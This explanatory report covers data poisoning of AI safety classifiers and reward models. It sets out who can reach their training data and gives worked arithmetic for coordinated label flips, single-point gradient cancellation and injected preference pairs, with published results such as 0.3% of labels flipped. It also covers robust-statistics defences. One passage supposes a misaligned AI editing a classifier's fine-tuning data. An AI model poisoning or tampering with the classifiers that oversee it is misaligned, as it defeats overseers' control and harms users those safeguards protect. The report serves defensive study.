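# Data Poisoning of AI Safety Classifiers and Reward Models, and the Robust-Statistics Defences

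## Safety classifiers, reward models and the data an attacker can reach

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a machine-learning model learns. It matters for AI safety because developers control chatbots partly with safety classifiers and reward models, which both learn from labelled examples. A safety classifier labels text, or a language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), as harmful or harmless, so that the operator can block harmful exchanges. A reward model scores how good an answer is, and developers use the scores to train a language model to give better answers. An attacker who can add a few examples to either training set may change what the model learns if the examples all push it in the same direction. Most of the defences come from robust statistics, the branch of statistics concerned with estimates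 that stay reliable when some of the data is bad. They limit the weight of single examples, average around the centre of the data, or take votes.

### How developers train a safety classifier

A safety classifier runs alongside a chatbot. It takes in the user's message, the chatbot's answer or both, and outputs a score for how likely the text is to be harmful. If the score is above a threshold the operator sets, the system refuses to answer or cuts the answer off. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes how to train a safety classifier almost entirely on machine-written examples.

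They begin with a "constitution", a list of written rules for what to block and what to let through. The rules class explaining high-school chemistry as harmless and purifying restricted chemicals as harmful. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for the general public, gives a simpler example, in which the rules permit recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas. A language model without safety training then writes queries across all the categories, with harmful and harmless answers to each, and another model filters out accidental refusals. Software creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and recasting them as known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). A further model invents new attacks. They also mix in ordinary harmless text to keep the classifier from flagging innocent questions. Finally, they fine-tune an existing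 language model, continuing its training on these examples until it predicts the labels.

In automated tests, the resulting system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds not included in training, compared with 14% for the same chatbot without the classifiers, while refusals of real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. More training data made the classifiers more robust, which gives developers a reason to keep adding it. But Sharma and colleagues warn that low-quality attack examples can make a classifier worse, which can happen without deliberate poisoning.

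The 2026 successor keeps this recipe for the data and changes what sits on top. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, judge each answer together with its question, because attackers had found ways to get answers in code words that look innocent alone. A cheap first stage screens everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. That first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the chatbot's own activations:

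p(harmful) = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations, and training sets the weights W and the constant b. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The whole system flagged 0.05% of queries in a month of real traffic. For the probe experiments, the team took labels from an already trained classifier instead of directly from the synthetic pipeline. An error planted in the older classifier's data could therefore pass into the probe without the attacker tampering with anything new.

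The method has spread beyond Anthropic. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open-weights classifier whose developers also settle on a constitution before they generate any examples.

### Reward models and preference pairs

A reward model learns from preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one. Nobody has to decide that an answer deserves 7.3 points. Developers typically take a language model and add a layer that outputs one number, the reward r, and they tie the numbers to the labels with the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

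P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Suppose the model scores answer a at 2 and answer b at 1. The gap is 1, and σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368) ≈ 0.73, so the model predicts that labellers will prefer a about 73 times in 100. Adding ten to both scores would not change the prediction, which depends only on the gap.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels more probable. For each pair, the penalty is −log of the probability that the model gave to the recorded winner, here 0.31 if the label favours a and 1.31 if it favours b. The size of the gradient on the score gap is one minus that probability. A correct label therefore widens the gap with a gradient of 0.27, while a reversed label narrows it with a gradient of 0.73, nearly three times as large. Labels that the model rated improbable get the most weight, and wrong labels tend to be among them.

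The developers then train the chatbot to earn high rewards while staying close to its starting point, so a distortion in the reward model carries over to the chatbot. Some newer reward models, including those in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), write a critique of the answer before they score it, but they too depend on preference data.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the language model can supply the reward itself:

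r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

In this expression, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer y after prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a frozen reference copy, and β sets how much departures from the copy count. The derivation also leaves a term that depends only on the prompt, but it cancels in the difference between two rewards. Developers put this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and minimise the same penalty over the same pairs. A corrupted pair then alters the chatbot's training directly, with no intermediate reward model to inspect.

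### Who can reach the data

Paid annotators have the most obvious access to preference data. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers spend hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars on this data, mostly through specialised data companies. Each annotator chooses the labels for the pairs they are shown. Contractors can also supply classifier data, as when Sharma and colleagues collected harmless examples from outside contractors and excluded users' conversations. One version of their classifier also used harmless text from preference datasets, so the training data for classifiers and reward models can overlap.

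Ordinary users can influence the labels wherever developers turn feedback into training data. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, for example, has about 349,000 training pairs, labelled using Reddit users' up- and down-votes. Anyone can vote on Reddit, including a person with several accounts.

People who publish datasets can also reach the training data, because preference data is expensive and many developers download it. Rafailov and colleagues describe reusing public preference datasets as the practical course for DPO. Hugging Face alone hosts over 100,000 public datasets, according to Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), warns in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning that an adversary with little money could control a fraction of the public data that developers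 train on.

Attackers can still reach a classifier's training data when developers use synthetic data. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes only on conversations from red-teamers (people invited to attack the system) whose exchanges had never gone into classifier training, which implies that other red-teamers' exchanges had. Some pipelines also generate variants of newly caught jailbreaks. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed that text from outsiders can enter a classifier's training set this way and multiply there. In their work, 18 source examples were enough to produce about 1% of a 6,000-example set.

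Insiders have the most direct access to training data. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) consider an employee or a misaligned AI that can edit a classifier's fine-tuning data, and suggest that companies restrict access to that data.

### Means and budget

These people differ in what they can do to the data. A dishonest annotator can often do little more than flip labels, which means reversing the label of an existing example without changing its content. The publisher of a dataset can inject new examples, choosing both the content and the label. Injection is the stronger attack because the attacker can write examples about a topic that the honest data hardly covers. Outsiders whose text enters a synthetic pipeline fall somewhere between the two, since they influence the content but the pipeline assigns the label. NIST calls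 an attack "clean-label" when the attacker does not control the labels, though a pipeline that mislabels its input can still produce examples that are plainly wrong.

Researchers measure the size of an attack in two ways. One is the contamination fraction ε, the share of the training data that is corrupted. Work in robust statistics nearly always uses ε, as do many experiments. For example, *PoisonBench*, a test of 22 language models on poisoned preference data, reports a log-linear relation between the poisoned share and the size of the effect. The other measure is K, the number of corrupted examples. In a set of n examples, ε = K/n, so 100 corrupted examples are 1% of 10,000 but only 0.01% of a million.

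A poisoning attack can look more or less feasible depending on whether the poisoned data is measured as a percentage of the training set or as a number of samples. Souly and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that earlier work on language-model pretraining assumed a fixed percentage. Larger models train on more data, so under that assumption an attacker needs more poisoned text as models grow. This makes the threat seem less serious for larger models, but it isn't if a fixed number of samples is enough.

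### Three goals, and three answers to "how many?"

An attacker may want a **general shift**, which changes the model's verdicts on all kinds of input. A classifier might flag too much content of every kind, or a reward model might favour long answers on any subject. NIST classes attacks that degrade a model's overall performance as "availability" attacks, and observes that standard measures such as accuracy usually reveal the damage. An attacker who flips labels may also need to alter a large percentage of the data to cause it.

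A **change of score for one target** leaves the rest of the model as it was. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) injected preference pairs to make a reward model favour answers that praised or attacked one named company or group, such as Coca-Cola. They added 2,000 pairs to a dataset of about 44,000. The attack raised the share of comparisons in which the reward model ranked such an answer above the one people had preferred from 22% to 88%. The model's accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at 72%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have missed the attack.

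A **hidden exception**, usually called a backdoor, is narrower still. The model behaves normally unless the input contains a feature the attacker chose, such as a particular phrase. The attacker has to put that feature into the input later, and NIST notes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. Attacking a target, as described in the previous paragraph, does not require control over the inputs, because ordinary users ask about Coca Cola anyway.

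The same corrupted examples compete with different amounts of honest data depending on whether the attacker wants a general shift, an effect on a single target or a hidden exception. Suppose an attacker adds 60 pairs about a company to a set of 100,000 preference pairs, 50 of which already concern that company. The added pairs are 0.06% of the whole set and will barely change any overall average, but they are 55% of the pairs about the company. If all 60 also contain a phrase that appears in no honest pair, they are the model's only evidence about that phrase. For a general shift, the natural measure of the poison is therefore its fraction of all the data. For a single target, a closer measure is its fraction of the data about that target, and NIST reports that attacks on a subgroup of inputs need poisoned examples in proportion to the subgroup's size. For a hidden exception, the number of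 poisoned examples may be a better guide.

### Random errors and coordinated ones

Preference data contains many doubtful labels even without an attacker. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the labels as judgments made under time pressure and ambiguity, on which reasonable annotators may disagree. Errors that arise this way do much less damage than the same number of errors chosen by an attacker.

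Suppose annotators who do not care about length compare 1,000 pairs of long and short answers, and the long answer wins 500 times. If 50 labels are then flipped at random, about 25 flips take a win from the long answers and about 25 add one, so the total stays near 500 and the reward model still does not reward length. Random errors can weaken a real preference (a 90% win rate would drop to 86%), but they do not create one. An attacker with the same 50 flips uses them all on pairs that the short answer had won. Long answers now win 550 times, and the Bradley–Terry fit gives them a reward advantage of log(550/450), or 0.20, on every prompt. These 50 flips are coordinated outliers, which are corrupted points chosen together so that their effects add up. A reviewer who checked them one at a time would see annotators who happened to prefer the longer answer.

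## How far a few points can move an average or a trained model

The 50 coordinated flips were damaging because the Bradley–Terry fit adds up labels without discounting those that all lean one way. An ordinary average has the same weakness, and its arithmetic is simpler. The same arithmetic applies to training, because each training step averages over the examples.

### Five corrupted scores among a hundred

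Suppose 100 people score an answer. Ninety-five are honest, and an attacker supplies the other five scores, so ε is 0.05. To exclude sampling noise, assume the honest scores follow a normal distribution exactly, with mean and median 0 and standard deviation 1.

If the attacker sets all five scores to 3, the mean becomes (95 × 0 + 5 × 3)/100 = 0.15, and if the attacker sets them to 1,000, it becomes 50. The mean moves in proportion to the distance between the attacker's scores and the rest, without limit.

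The median depends only on the order of the scores. Without the attacker, it is the 48th honest score. Adding five corrupted scores at the high end moves it to halfway between the 50th and 51st honest scores, which are about 0.05 and 0.08. The median therefore rises by about 0.07, whether the corrupted scores are 3 or 1,000.

A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the scores at each end and averages the rest. Dropping five at each end removes every corrupted score in both cases, but the result still moves by 0.11 because the trimming also removes the five lowest honest scores and no honest scores at the high end.

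If a coin toss instead decides whether each of the five goes to 3 or −3, they split three to two in 20 of the 32 possible outcomes, and the mean moves by only 0.03. All five land on the same side in 2 of the 32. The difference between coordinated and random scores grows with more data, because the sum of K random signs is typically about √K in size. Among 10,000 scores, 500 coordinated ones at 3 still move the mean by 0.15, but 500 with random signs typically move it by about 0.007.

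### Huber's contamination model

The standard model of bad data carries the name of the statistician Peter Huber. Each point comes from the honest distribution G with probability 1 − ε, and from some other distribution H with probability ε:

F = (1 − ε)G + εH

H can be any distribution. The mean of F differs from the mean of G by ε times the gap between the means of H and G. Loh (2023) uses this calculation in *Robust statistics* to show how fragile the mean is. In the example, H puts all its weight on 3, so the mean shifts by 0.05 × 3 = 0.15.

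An attacker in this model cannot tailor the corrupted points to the honest ones in the sample, but can still make them all pull in the same direction. In the MIT lecture notes *Robust Statistics*, Bahng and Zhang (2026) describe a stronger adversary who sees the whole sample, knows the algorithm and replaces any εn of the n points. They also call this "Huber contamination", although Huber's own model is the mixture above. The difference matters when an insider can delete honest points as well as add bad ones. If the insider starts with 100 honest scores and replaces the five lowest with 3s, the mean moves by 0.25 instead of 0.15.

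Frank Hampel, who coined many of the terms used below, considers Huber's model too narrow in theory, but writes in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005) that it captures the most important departures from ideal data.

No estimate can avoid the shift altogether. Take two honest populations, both normal with standard deviation 1, one centred at −0.066 and the other at 0.066. They overlap so much that an attacker who contaminates 5% of each can make the resulting data identical. Any estimate must then give the same answer for both, so it is wrong by at least 0.066 for one of them. The median's worst error is also 0.066, so no estimate has a smaller worst-case error. Bahng and Zhang use the same kind of argument to show that the unavoidable error for normal data grows in proportion to ε. At ε = 1/2 the attacker can make any two populations look alike, and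 no method can identify which half of the data is honest.

### The influence function

Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treats an estimate T as a function of the whole distribution and takes its derivative. Put a tiny weight t on one added point at x, and write δₓ for the distribution that sits entirely at x. The influence function is the rate at which the estimate changes:

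IF(x) = lim (t → 0) [T((1 − t)G + tδₓ) − T(G)] / t

For the mean of the honest scores, the numerator is tx, so IF(x) = x. For the median, IF(x) is +1.25 at any point to the right of centre and −1.25 at any point to the left, where 1.25 is 1 divided by twice the height of the bell curve at its middle. Multiplying IF(x) by ε estimates how far a coordinated group at x shifts the mean or median. With the group at 3, the estimate is 0.15 for the mean, which is exact, and 0.063 for the median, where the true shift is 0.066.

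An estimate has **bounded influence** if IF(x) stays below some fixed limit for every x. The median and the trimmed mean have bounded influence, but the mean does not.

Statisticians can choose the shape of the influence function directly. They pick a function ψ that says how hard a point pulls at a given distance, and let T be the value at which the pulls balance:

Σ ψ(xᵢ − T) = 0

The influence function is then proportional to ψ. Setting ψ(u) = u gives the mean. Huber's best-known choice uses ψ(u) = u between −k and k and holds ψ constant beyond each cutoff. With k = 1.5, a score at 1,000 has the same influence as one at 1.5.

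With other choices of ψ, the pull rises and then falls to 0 as a point moves farther away. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, calls the resulting estimates **redescending**. One example is Tukey's biweight, where ψ(u) = u(1 − (u/c)²)² up to the cutoff c and 0 beyond it. With the usual c of 4.685, the pull peaks at a distance of about 2.1, and a score at 1,000 has no pull.

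The table gives the shift that five corrupted scores cause in each estimate, with the honest standard deviation taken as known.

| Estimate | Five at 2 | Five at 3 | Five at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.15 | 50 |
| Trimmed mean (five off each end) | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Huber's ψ, k = 1.5 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Tukey's biweight | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Median | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

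The choice of estimate matters a great deal in the right-hand column but hardly at all in the left-hand one. Against five scores at 2, a value that a few of the honest scores exceed, the robust estimates do little better than the plain mean. An attacker who knows that the defender uses the biweight will choose scores near 2 rather than extreme ones.

The zero in the biweight's row also depends on where the search for T starts. The pulls balance at T = 1,000 too, because the five corrupted scores equal the estimate and every honest score is far enough away to get zero weight. Starting the search from the median avoids that solution.

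### The breakdown point

The influence function describes a tiny weight, and an attacker may control more than that. Hampel recalls in his 2005 discussion that he wanted some indication of how far from the model the linear approximation would remain useful. His answer was the **breakdown point**, the smallest contamination fraction that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. He introduced it in his 1968 thesis and, in slightly different form, in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (1971). In Huber's model it is the smallest ε for which

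sup over H of |T((1 − ε)G + εH) − T(G)| = ∞

Hampel's definition of the breakdown point uses the Prokhorov distance, a more general distance between distributions, but he accepts simpler versions where they suffice. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, list David Donoho and Huber among those who developed the idea further. In the finite-sample version, the attacker replaces m of the n points, and the breakdown point is the smallest fraction m/n that lets the attacker move the estimate arbitrarily far.

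One corrupted point (m = 1) is enough to break down the mean, while the median breaks down only when half the data is corrupt. The trimmed mean in the example can tolerate at most five corrupted scores. If there are six at 1,000 among 94 uncorrupted ones, trimming removes only five, and the sixth raises the average of the remaining 90 scores to about 11. Huber proved that estimates with a bounded ψ that never decreases have a breakdown point of 1/2, given symmetry. The same holds for redescending estimates if the penalty function whose slope is ψ grows without limit. The biweight's penalty levels off, so this guarantee does not cover it.

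A high breakdown point guarantees only that the estimate stays finite. With a quarter of the scores corrupted, the median is well short of breaking down but has still moved by 0.43. Hampel's rule of thumb is that extrapolation from the influence function is very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and usable even somewhat past half of it. This overstates the accuracy for the median. At a quarter of its breakdown point (ε = 0.125), the extrapolation gives a shift of 0.16 when the true shift is 0.18, and at half (ε = 0.25) it gives 0.31 when the true shift is 0.43.

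### Why outlier tests miss coordinated points

Deleting suspected bad points before taking an ordinary mean can fail because the corrupted points affect the mean and standard deviation used to detect them. A common rule flags anything more than three standard deviations from the mean. Five scores at 3 raise the mean to 0.15 and the standard deviation to 1.17, so they are only 2.4 standard deviations out and the rule keeps them.

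Larger groups of outliers can go undetected however far they lie from the honest scores. Ten scores at 1,000 among 90 honest ones raise the mean to 100 and the standard deviation to just over 300. Each of the ten lies 900 above the mean, just under three standard deviations, so the rule flags nothing. Loh warns that several outliers may "mask" each other in this way, and that it is hard to recognise outliers without a fairly robust estimate to start from. According to Hampel, breakdown points alone explained why various rejection rules had performed unexpectedly badly.

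Measuring each score's distance from the median, in units of a robust measure of spread, would expose the ten scores at 1,000 but not five at 2, because honest scores lie there too. Any test that removed those five would also remove honest data.

An attacker who controls a fraction ε of the points and keeps them within the normal spread of the data can shift the mean by roughly ε times their distance from it. If 5% of the scores are corrupted and lie 2 standard deviations from the mean, the shift is 0.10 standard deviations. With about 100 scores, that is no larger than the chance error in the mean. With 10,000 scores, the chance error falls to 0.01, but the shift stays at 0.10 if the attacker still controls 5% of them, so collecting more data does not help. The possible shift also grows with the number of dimensions. A typical honest point in d dimensions lies about √d from the centre, and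 Bahng and Zhang show that corrupted points can blend in at that distance, all on one side, and shift the mean by ε√d. The geometric median and other multidimensional averages are designed to limit this shift.

### From averages to training

Gradient descent trains a model by repeating one small step. For each example i it computes the gradient gᵢ, the direction in which the loss on that example rises fastest, and then moves the weights w the other way:

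w ← w − η · (1/n) Σ gᵢ

Here η scales the step. The update uses an ordinary mean of the examples' gradients, so a single example with a large enough gradient can move the parameters any distance in any direction.

The attacker wants to control where training ends, which is where the average gradient is zero. To do this, the attacker could choose the weights the model should learn, calculate the honest data's total gradient at those weights, and add examples whose gradients cancel it.

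Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, uses this recipe to show that one point is enough. In linear regression the model predicts αᵀx, the weighted sum of the features x with weights α. Its loss on an example with label y is ½(αᵀx − y)², so the gradient is (αᵀx − y)x. Let α be any target the attacker likes, and let G be the sum of the honest gradients at α. The attacker adds one example:

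x = −G, y = αᵀx − 1

The poisoned example's prediction error at α is αᵀx − y = 1, so its gradient is x, which equals −G. The honest examples' gradients add up to G, so the total gradient is zero. Because the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), a point with zero gradient is a minimum, and the regression learns α. The proof holds for any number of honest examples.

Suppose 95 honest examples all have feature 1 and label 0. A model with a single weight, trained on them, learns w = 0. An attacker who wants w = 10 calculates that G = 950 and adds one example with feature −950 and label −9,501. The retrained model predicts −9,500 for the attacker's example, an error of 1, but its error on every honest example is 10. A defender who removed the worst-fitting examples would therefore throw out honest data.

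### Logistic regression resists some targets

Logistic regression is closer to the safety classifiers and reward models this report covers. A linear probe is a logistic regression, and so is the last layer of a reward model if the layers beneath it stay fixed, because the Bradley–Terry formula then becomes a logistic regression on the difference between two answers' features. Hoang states the single-point result for logistic regression too, but the example in that half of the proof does not have the gradient the proof requires. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) had already shown that for some targets no example has the required gradient.

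The gradient is now (σ(αᵀx) − y)x, with y equal to 0 or 1. For an example labelled 0, the gradient's dot product with the target α is tσ(t), where t = αᵀx. This grows without limit when t is large and positive. When t is negative, σ(t) shrinks faster than |t| grows, and the product never falls below −0.28. Examples labelled 1 have the same floor. If the honest gradients sum to G, the attacker needs at least αᵀG/0.28 examples to cancel them. If αᵀG is 0.28 or less, one example is enough, placed at the right distance in the direction of −G.

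A target model is hard for an attacker to reach when it is confidently wrong about the honest data. Suppose a classifier has one weight and no constant, p(harmful) = σ(wx), and the honest data is 95 examples with x = 1 and the label "harmful". The attacker needs to add 250 examples to make the classifier learn w = −1, which gives each honest example a 27% chance of being harmful.

The limit applies only to how confident a single point can make the model in its errors. A verdict depends on which side of the threshold the score falls, so a small shift can still change it. Suppose the operator blocks anything above 50%. A single example with x = 100 and the label "harmless" brings w to about −0.001, and the classifier then gives each of the 95 harmful examples a probability just under 50% and lets them all through.

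Lu and colleagues also found that poisoning can do serious damage without reaching its target. They trained logistic regression on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and aimed for weights that would cut accuracy from 92% to 21%. By their formula, reaching those weights exactly would take about 115 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. Yet 10 for every 100 lowered accuracy by 64 percentage points, and 3 for every 100 lowered it by 23. A small convolutional neural network lost about 10 points with 3 for every 100. They assumed an attacker with close knowledge of the model and access to the clean training data, which an outsider would rarely have.

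### Bounding the features

All the single-point attacks above rely on a feature far outside the normal range. If the developer rejects or shrinks any x longer than some limit R, no example's gradient in logistic regression can be longer than R, because the factor σ(αᵀx) − y never exceeds 1 in absolute value. The combined gradient of K corrupted examples is therefore at most KR long. The combined gradient of the honest examples grows with their number, so one point no longer suffices for an arbitrary target, and the contamination fraction matters again. If the toy classifier accepts only features between −1 and 1, five contradictory examples leave its weight at log(95/5), or 2.9, and it still classifies all 95 honest examples correctly. The attacker would need more than 95 contradictory examples to reverse those classifications.

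Hoang notes that bounding the features blocks the single-point attack, but in linear regression this holds only if the labels are bounded too. Otherwise the attacker can keep x small and make y enormous, which produces the same gradient. This doesn't work on a Bradley–Terry reward model, because preference labels take only two values. Someone who poisons a probe through text also cannot set the activations directly. A single extreme example is therefore unlikely to take over these systems. The more realistic threat is many examples of ordinary size that all pull the model in the same direction.

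Limiting poisoned inputs to the range of clean ones reduces the damage but does not prevent it. When Lu and colleagues clipped their poisoned digit images to the range of the clean images, the loss of accuracy in logistic regression fell from 64 percentage points to 27 with the larger amount of poisoned data, and from 23 to 11 with the smaller. Another defence is to replace the mean of the gradients with a robust average, but Hoang's main theorem shows that an attacker can get around two such averages when the model has enough parameters.

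## How many corrupted preferences it takes to change a reward model

A preference label takes only two values, so corrupting one can change training by only a limited amount, which theorists have calculated exactly for simple models. An attacker who wants to change a reward model's judgement in general therefore has to corrupt a fixed share of the data, however large the dataset is. Changing the score of a single answer can take fewer corrupted labels. In one experiment, flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough to put the worst answer in the dataset ahead of all the others.

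### What one flipped label does to the gradient

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies DPO with a log-linear model, in which the probability of answer y to prompt x is proportional to exp(θᵀφ(x, y)). Here φ(x, y) is a fixed feature vector with norm at most 1, and training adjusts the weights θ. This is a simplification, since a real language model also learns its features.

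Take one preference pair and write Δφ for the features of the first answer minus those of the second. The label o is 1 if the first answer won and −1 if the second did. The reward gap between the two answers is βq, where q is θᵀΔφ minus a constant that depends on the reference model. The penalty for the pair is −log σ(oβq), and its gradient is

−oβ σ(−oβq) Δφ, with the recorded label

+oβ σ(oβq) Δφ, with the label flipped

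Since σ(z) and σ(−z) always add up to 1, the flip changes the gradient by

oβ Δφ

The weights θ no longer appear in the expression. In the earlier Bradley–Terry example, with a score gap of 1, the two gradients were 0.27 and 0.73 in opposite directions, so the flip changed the gradient by 1. With a gap of 5, the gradients would be 0.007 and 0.993, and the change would still be 1. A flip therefore shifts the gradient by the same amount at every stage of training, whatever the score gap. Some trimming defences use this fact.

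Each feature vector has norm at most 1, so Δφ has norm at most 2 and flipping a preference shifts the gradient by at most 2β. The same calculation works for a separate reward model if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, except that the shift is oΔφ, without the β. In a neural network, the gradients of the two answers' scores replace the fixed features in the formula. These gradients change with the weights, so the calculation is exact only for one setting of the weights at a time.

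### A minimum number of flips

Suppose the attacker wants training to end at the target weights θ†. Let g† be the total gradient of the honest data at those weights, including any penalty on large changes to the weights. As before, the total gradient there has to be zero, so the shifts from the flipped labels must add up to −g†. Each is at most 2β long. A set F of flips can therefore succeed only if

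|F| ≥ ‖g†‖ / (2β)

An attacker who only needs to get close to the target weights can leave a gradient of length ε uncancelled, which lowers the required number of corrupted preferences to (‖g†‖ − ε)/(2β). The trained weights then end up within ε/m of the target, where m is the smallest curvature of the loss.

Yang and colleagues point out that a small β makes each flip weaker, so cancelling a given g† may take more flips. But a developer would gain little protection by lowering β, because the gradients of the honest pairs contain the same factor and most of it cancels.

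The size of g† matters much more. It is a sum over the honest pairs, so it grows as pairs are added if the target conflicts with a pattern that runs through the whole dataset. In the earlier example, long answers won 500 of 1,000 comparisons with short ones. A reward model for this data could have a single feature, equal to 1 for the long answer and 0 for the short one. If an attacker wants it to predict a 55% win rate for long answers, the honest gradient at the target is 550 − 500 = 50. Each flip shifts that by 1, so the attack takes 50 flips. (The general formula allows for shifts of length 2 and gives a minimum of 25.) The share of pairs flipped stays at 5% as the dataset grows, so the same change takes 500 flips with 10,000 pairs and 50,000 with a million.

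Flips whose shifts point in different directions partly cancel, and Yang and colleagues use this to sharpen the limit. If B is the length of the largest shift and μ the largest cosine similarity between any two shifts, K flips can move the gradient by at most

B √(K + μK(K − 1))

For 100 flips, this comes to 10B if the shifts are all at right angles (μ = 0) and 100B if they may all point the same way (μ = 1). The same contrast between √K and K separates random errors from coordinated ones in an average. In practice, the sharper limit may not help a defender much, because two near-duplicate pairs anywhere in the dataset push μ close to 1, and the formula then gives almost the same answer as the simple one.

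Having enough flips does not guarantee success either, since the attacker can only use pairs that exist. Deciding whether any set of flips reaches a given target is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. This is weak protection, because particular cases can still be easy. On 50 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences data, a simple greedy search found the right seven flips in under a millisecond. However, the researchers had picked those flips first and defined the target as whatever they produced, which guaranteed a solution. The test shows that an attacker who knows the model's features can find a small set of flips quickly, but not how many flips a target of the attacker's own choosing would need. Even the seven flips in this test were 14% of the pairs.

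### Adding pairs instead of flipping labels

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, ask how many new pairs an attacker must add to n honest ones. They assume the attacker knows everything about the training and can write a pair of answers with any desired difference in features. For a linear reward model with target weights w and honest gradient G, they show that about wᵀG/0.28 added pairs are enough, where 0.28 is the constant that limited attacks on logistic regression in the previous section. From this they derive upper limits that grow in proportion to n, and they prove a similar limit for DPO.

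Yang and colleagues cite this work as showing that the attacker needs to add a number of pairs proportional to the dataset. The theorems are weaker than that. An upper limit shows that a certain number of pairs will do, and fewer might do as well. The paper's one lower limit for an existing dataset concerns DPO, and apart from rounding it is

K ≥ (λ/0.28) d² − n

Here d is the distance between the target weights and the reference weights, minus a tolerance, and λ is the strength of an extra penalty on moving the weights away from the reference. This limit falls as the dataset grows. With λ = 1 and d = 10 it is about 360 − n, so it rules out nothing once there are 360 honest pairs. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that it becomes vacuous for large n. Ordinary DPO also lacks the extra penalty. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), which proposes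 versions of DPO that tolerate a limited number of flips, gives a more careful version of the result, that a large poisoned set may be needed.

For a general change, the number of added pairs must still grow linearly with n. If the features are bounded, the gradient of an added pair is always shorter than 2β, so the minimum number of flips is also a minimum for additions. This minimum grows with n whenever g† does.

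In the example with long and short answers, an attacker needs about 111 added pairs to match the effect of 50 flips. An added pair in which the long answer wins contributes only 0.45 to the gradient at the target, because the model there already gives that outcome a 55% chance. A flip has a larger effect because it also removes an honest label favouring the short answer. An attacker who wants a general shift is therefore better placed as an annotator than as a publisher of extra data.

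### Experiments on reward models

The earliest experiments, from 2023 and 2024, used models that are now old and small, so the exact amounts of corrupted data they report are out of date. They still show clearly what determines how much an attack needs.

*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who can only flip labels. The attacker tries to make the reward model rank one outcome above the others. The researchers chose the hardest case, promoting the outcome that a cleanly trained model scored lowest. They tested attacks on four kinds of data: chatbot answers compared for harmlessness, movements of simulated robots, play in Atari video games, and Amazon product reviews. Success is the share of other outcomes that the promoted one beat. The table gives the best attack for each kind of data.

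| Data | Labels flipped | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | 0.3% | 100% |
| Amazon reviews | 1% | 60–70% |
| Amazon reviews | 5% | 100% |
| Amazon reviews, linear reward model | 10% | 100% |
| Robot "Hopper" | 5% | over 60% |
| Robot "Hopper" | 10% | about 90% |
| Robots "Reacher" and "Walker" | 10% | just over 50% |
| Atari games | 5% | nearly 50% |

People quote the figure in the first row, 0.3%, which is about 90 labels in the chatbot dataset of 30,000 pairs. The researchers ran this test only once because of the cost, and ran the others five times. They attribute the attack's success to the dataset's limited set of prompts and answers, with many of the answers nearly identical. Flipping comparisons that involve near-copies of the promoted answer changes much of what the model learns about it. A more varied dataset would probably be harder to attack, as the robot movements were.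 The 0.3% figure therefore applies to promoting one answer in one repetitive dataset, and the other rows show how much higher the percentage can be.

In most of these tests, the attack hardly reduced accuracy on ordinary pairs. The attacker did not need to see the whole dataset, since success declined only slowly when part of it was hidden. For the simulated robots, demoting the best outcome was somewhat easier than promoting the worst, and for Hopper, flipping 1% of the labels was almost always enough.

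Wu and colleagues tried three standard defences on the chatbot data, and none made a significant difference, even at a dose of 0.3%. The first removes pairs with unusual features, the second removes the pairs that an initial model fitted worst, and the third, ALIBI, adds randomness to the labels and then corrects for it. It is unsurprising that the first failed, because a flipped pair consists of two ordinary answers. The second probably failed because the flipped labels agree with one another, so the initial model learns to fit them well. ALIBI worked best on the Amazon reviews, where with 10% of labels flipped it cut the success of promotion from 100% to about 60%, and of demotion to about 40%.

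Baumgärtner and colleagues tested an attacker who adds pairs instead. Besides the attack on the dataset of 44,000 pairs described earlier, they added 3,500 pairs (1%) to the 349,000 in the Stanford data. In 90% of comparisons, the reward model then ranked the answer with the attacker's message above the one people had preferred, up from 65% without the added pairs. In the smaller dataset, adding 2,000 pairs (4.6%) brought this rate to 88%. The two attacks are much closer in number of pairs than in percentage, but the comparison is rough because the clean models started at such different rates.

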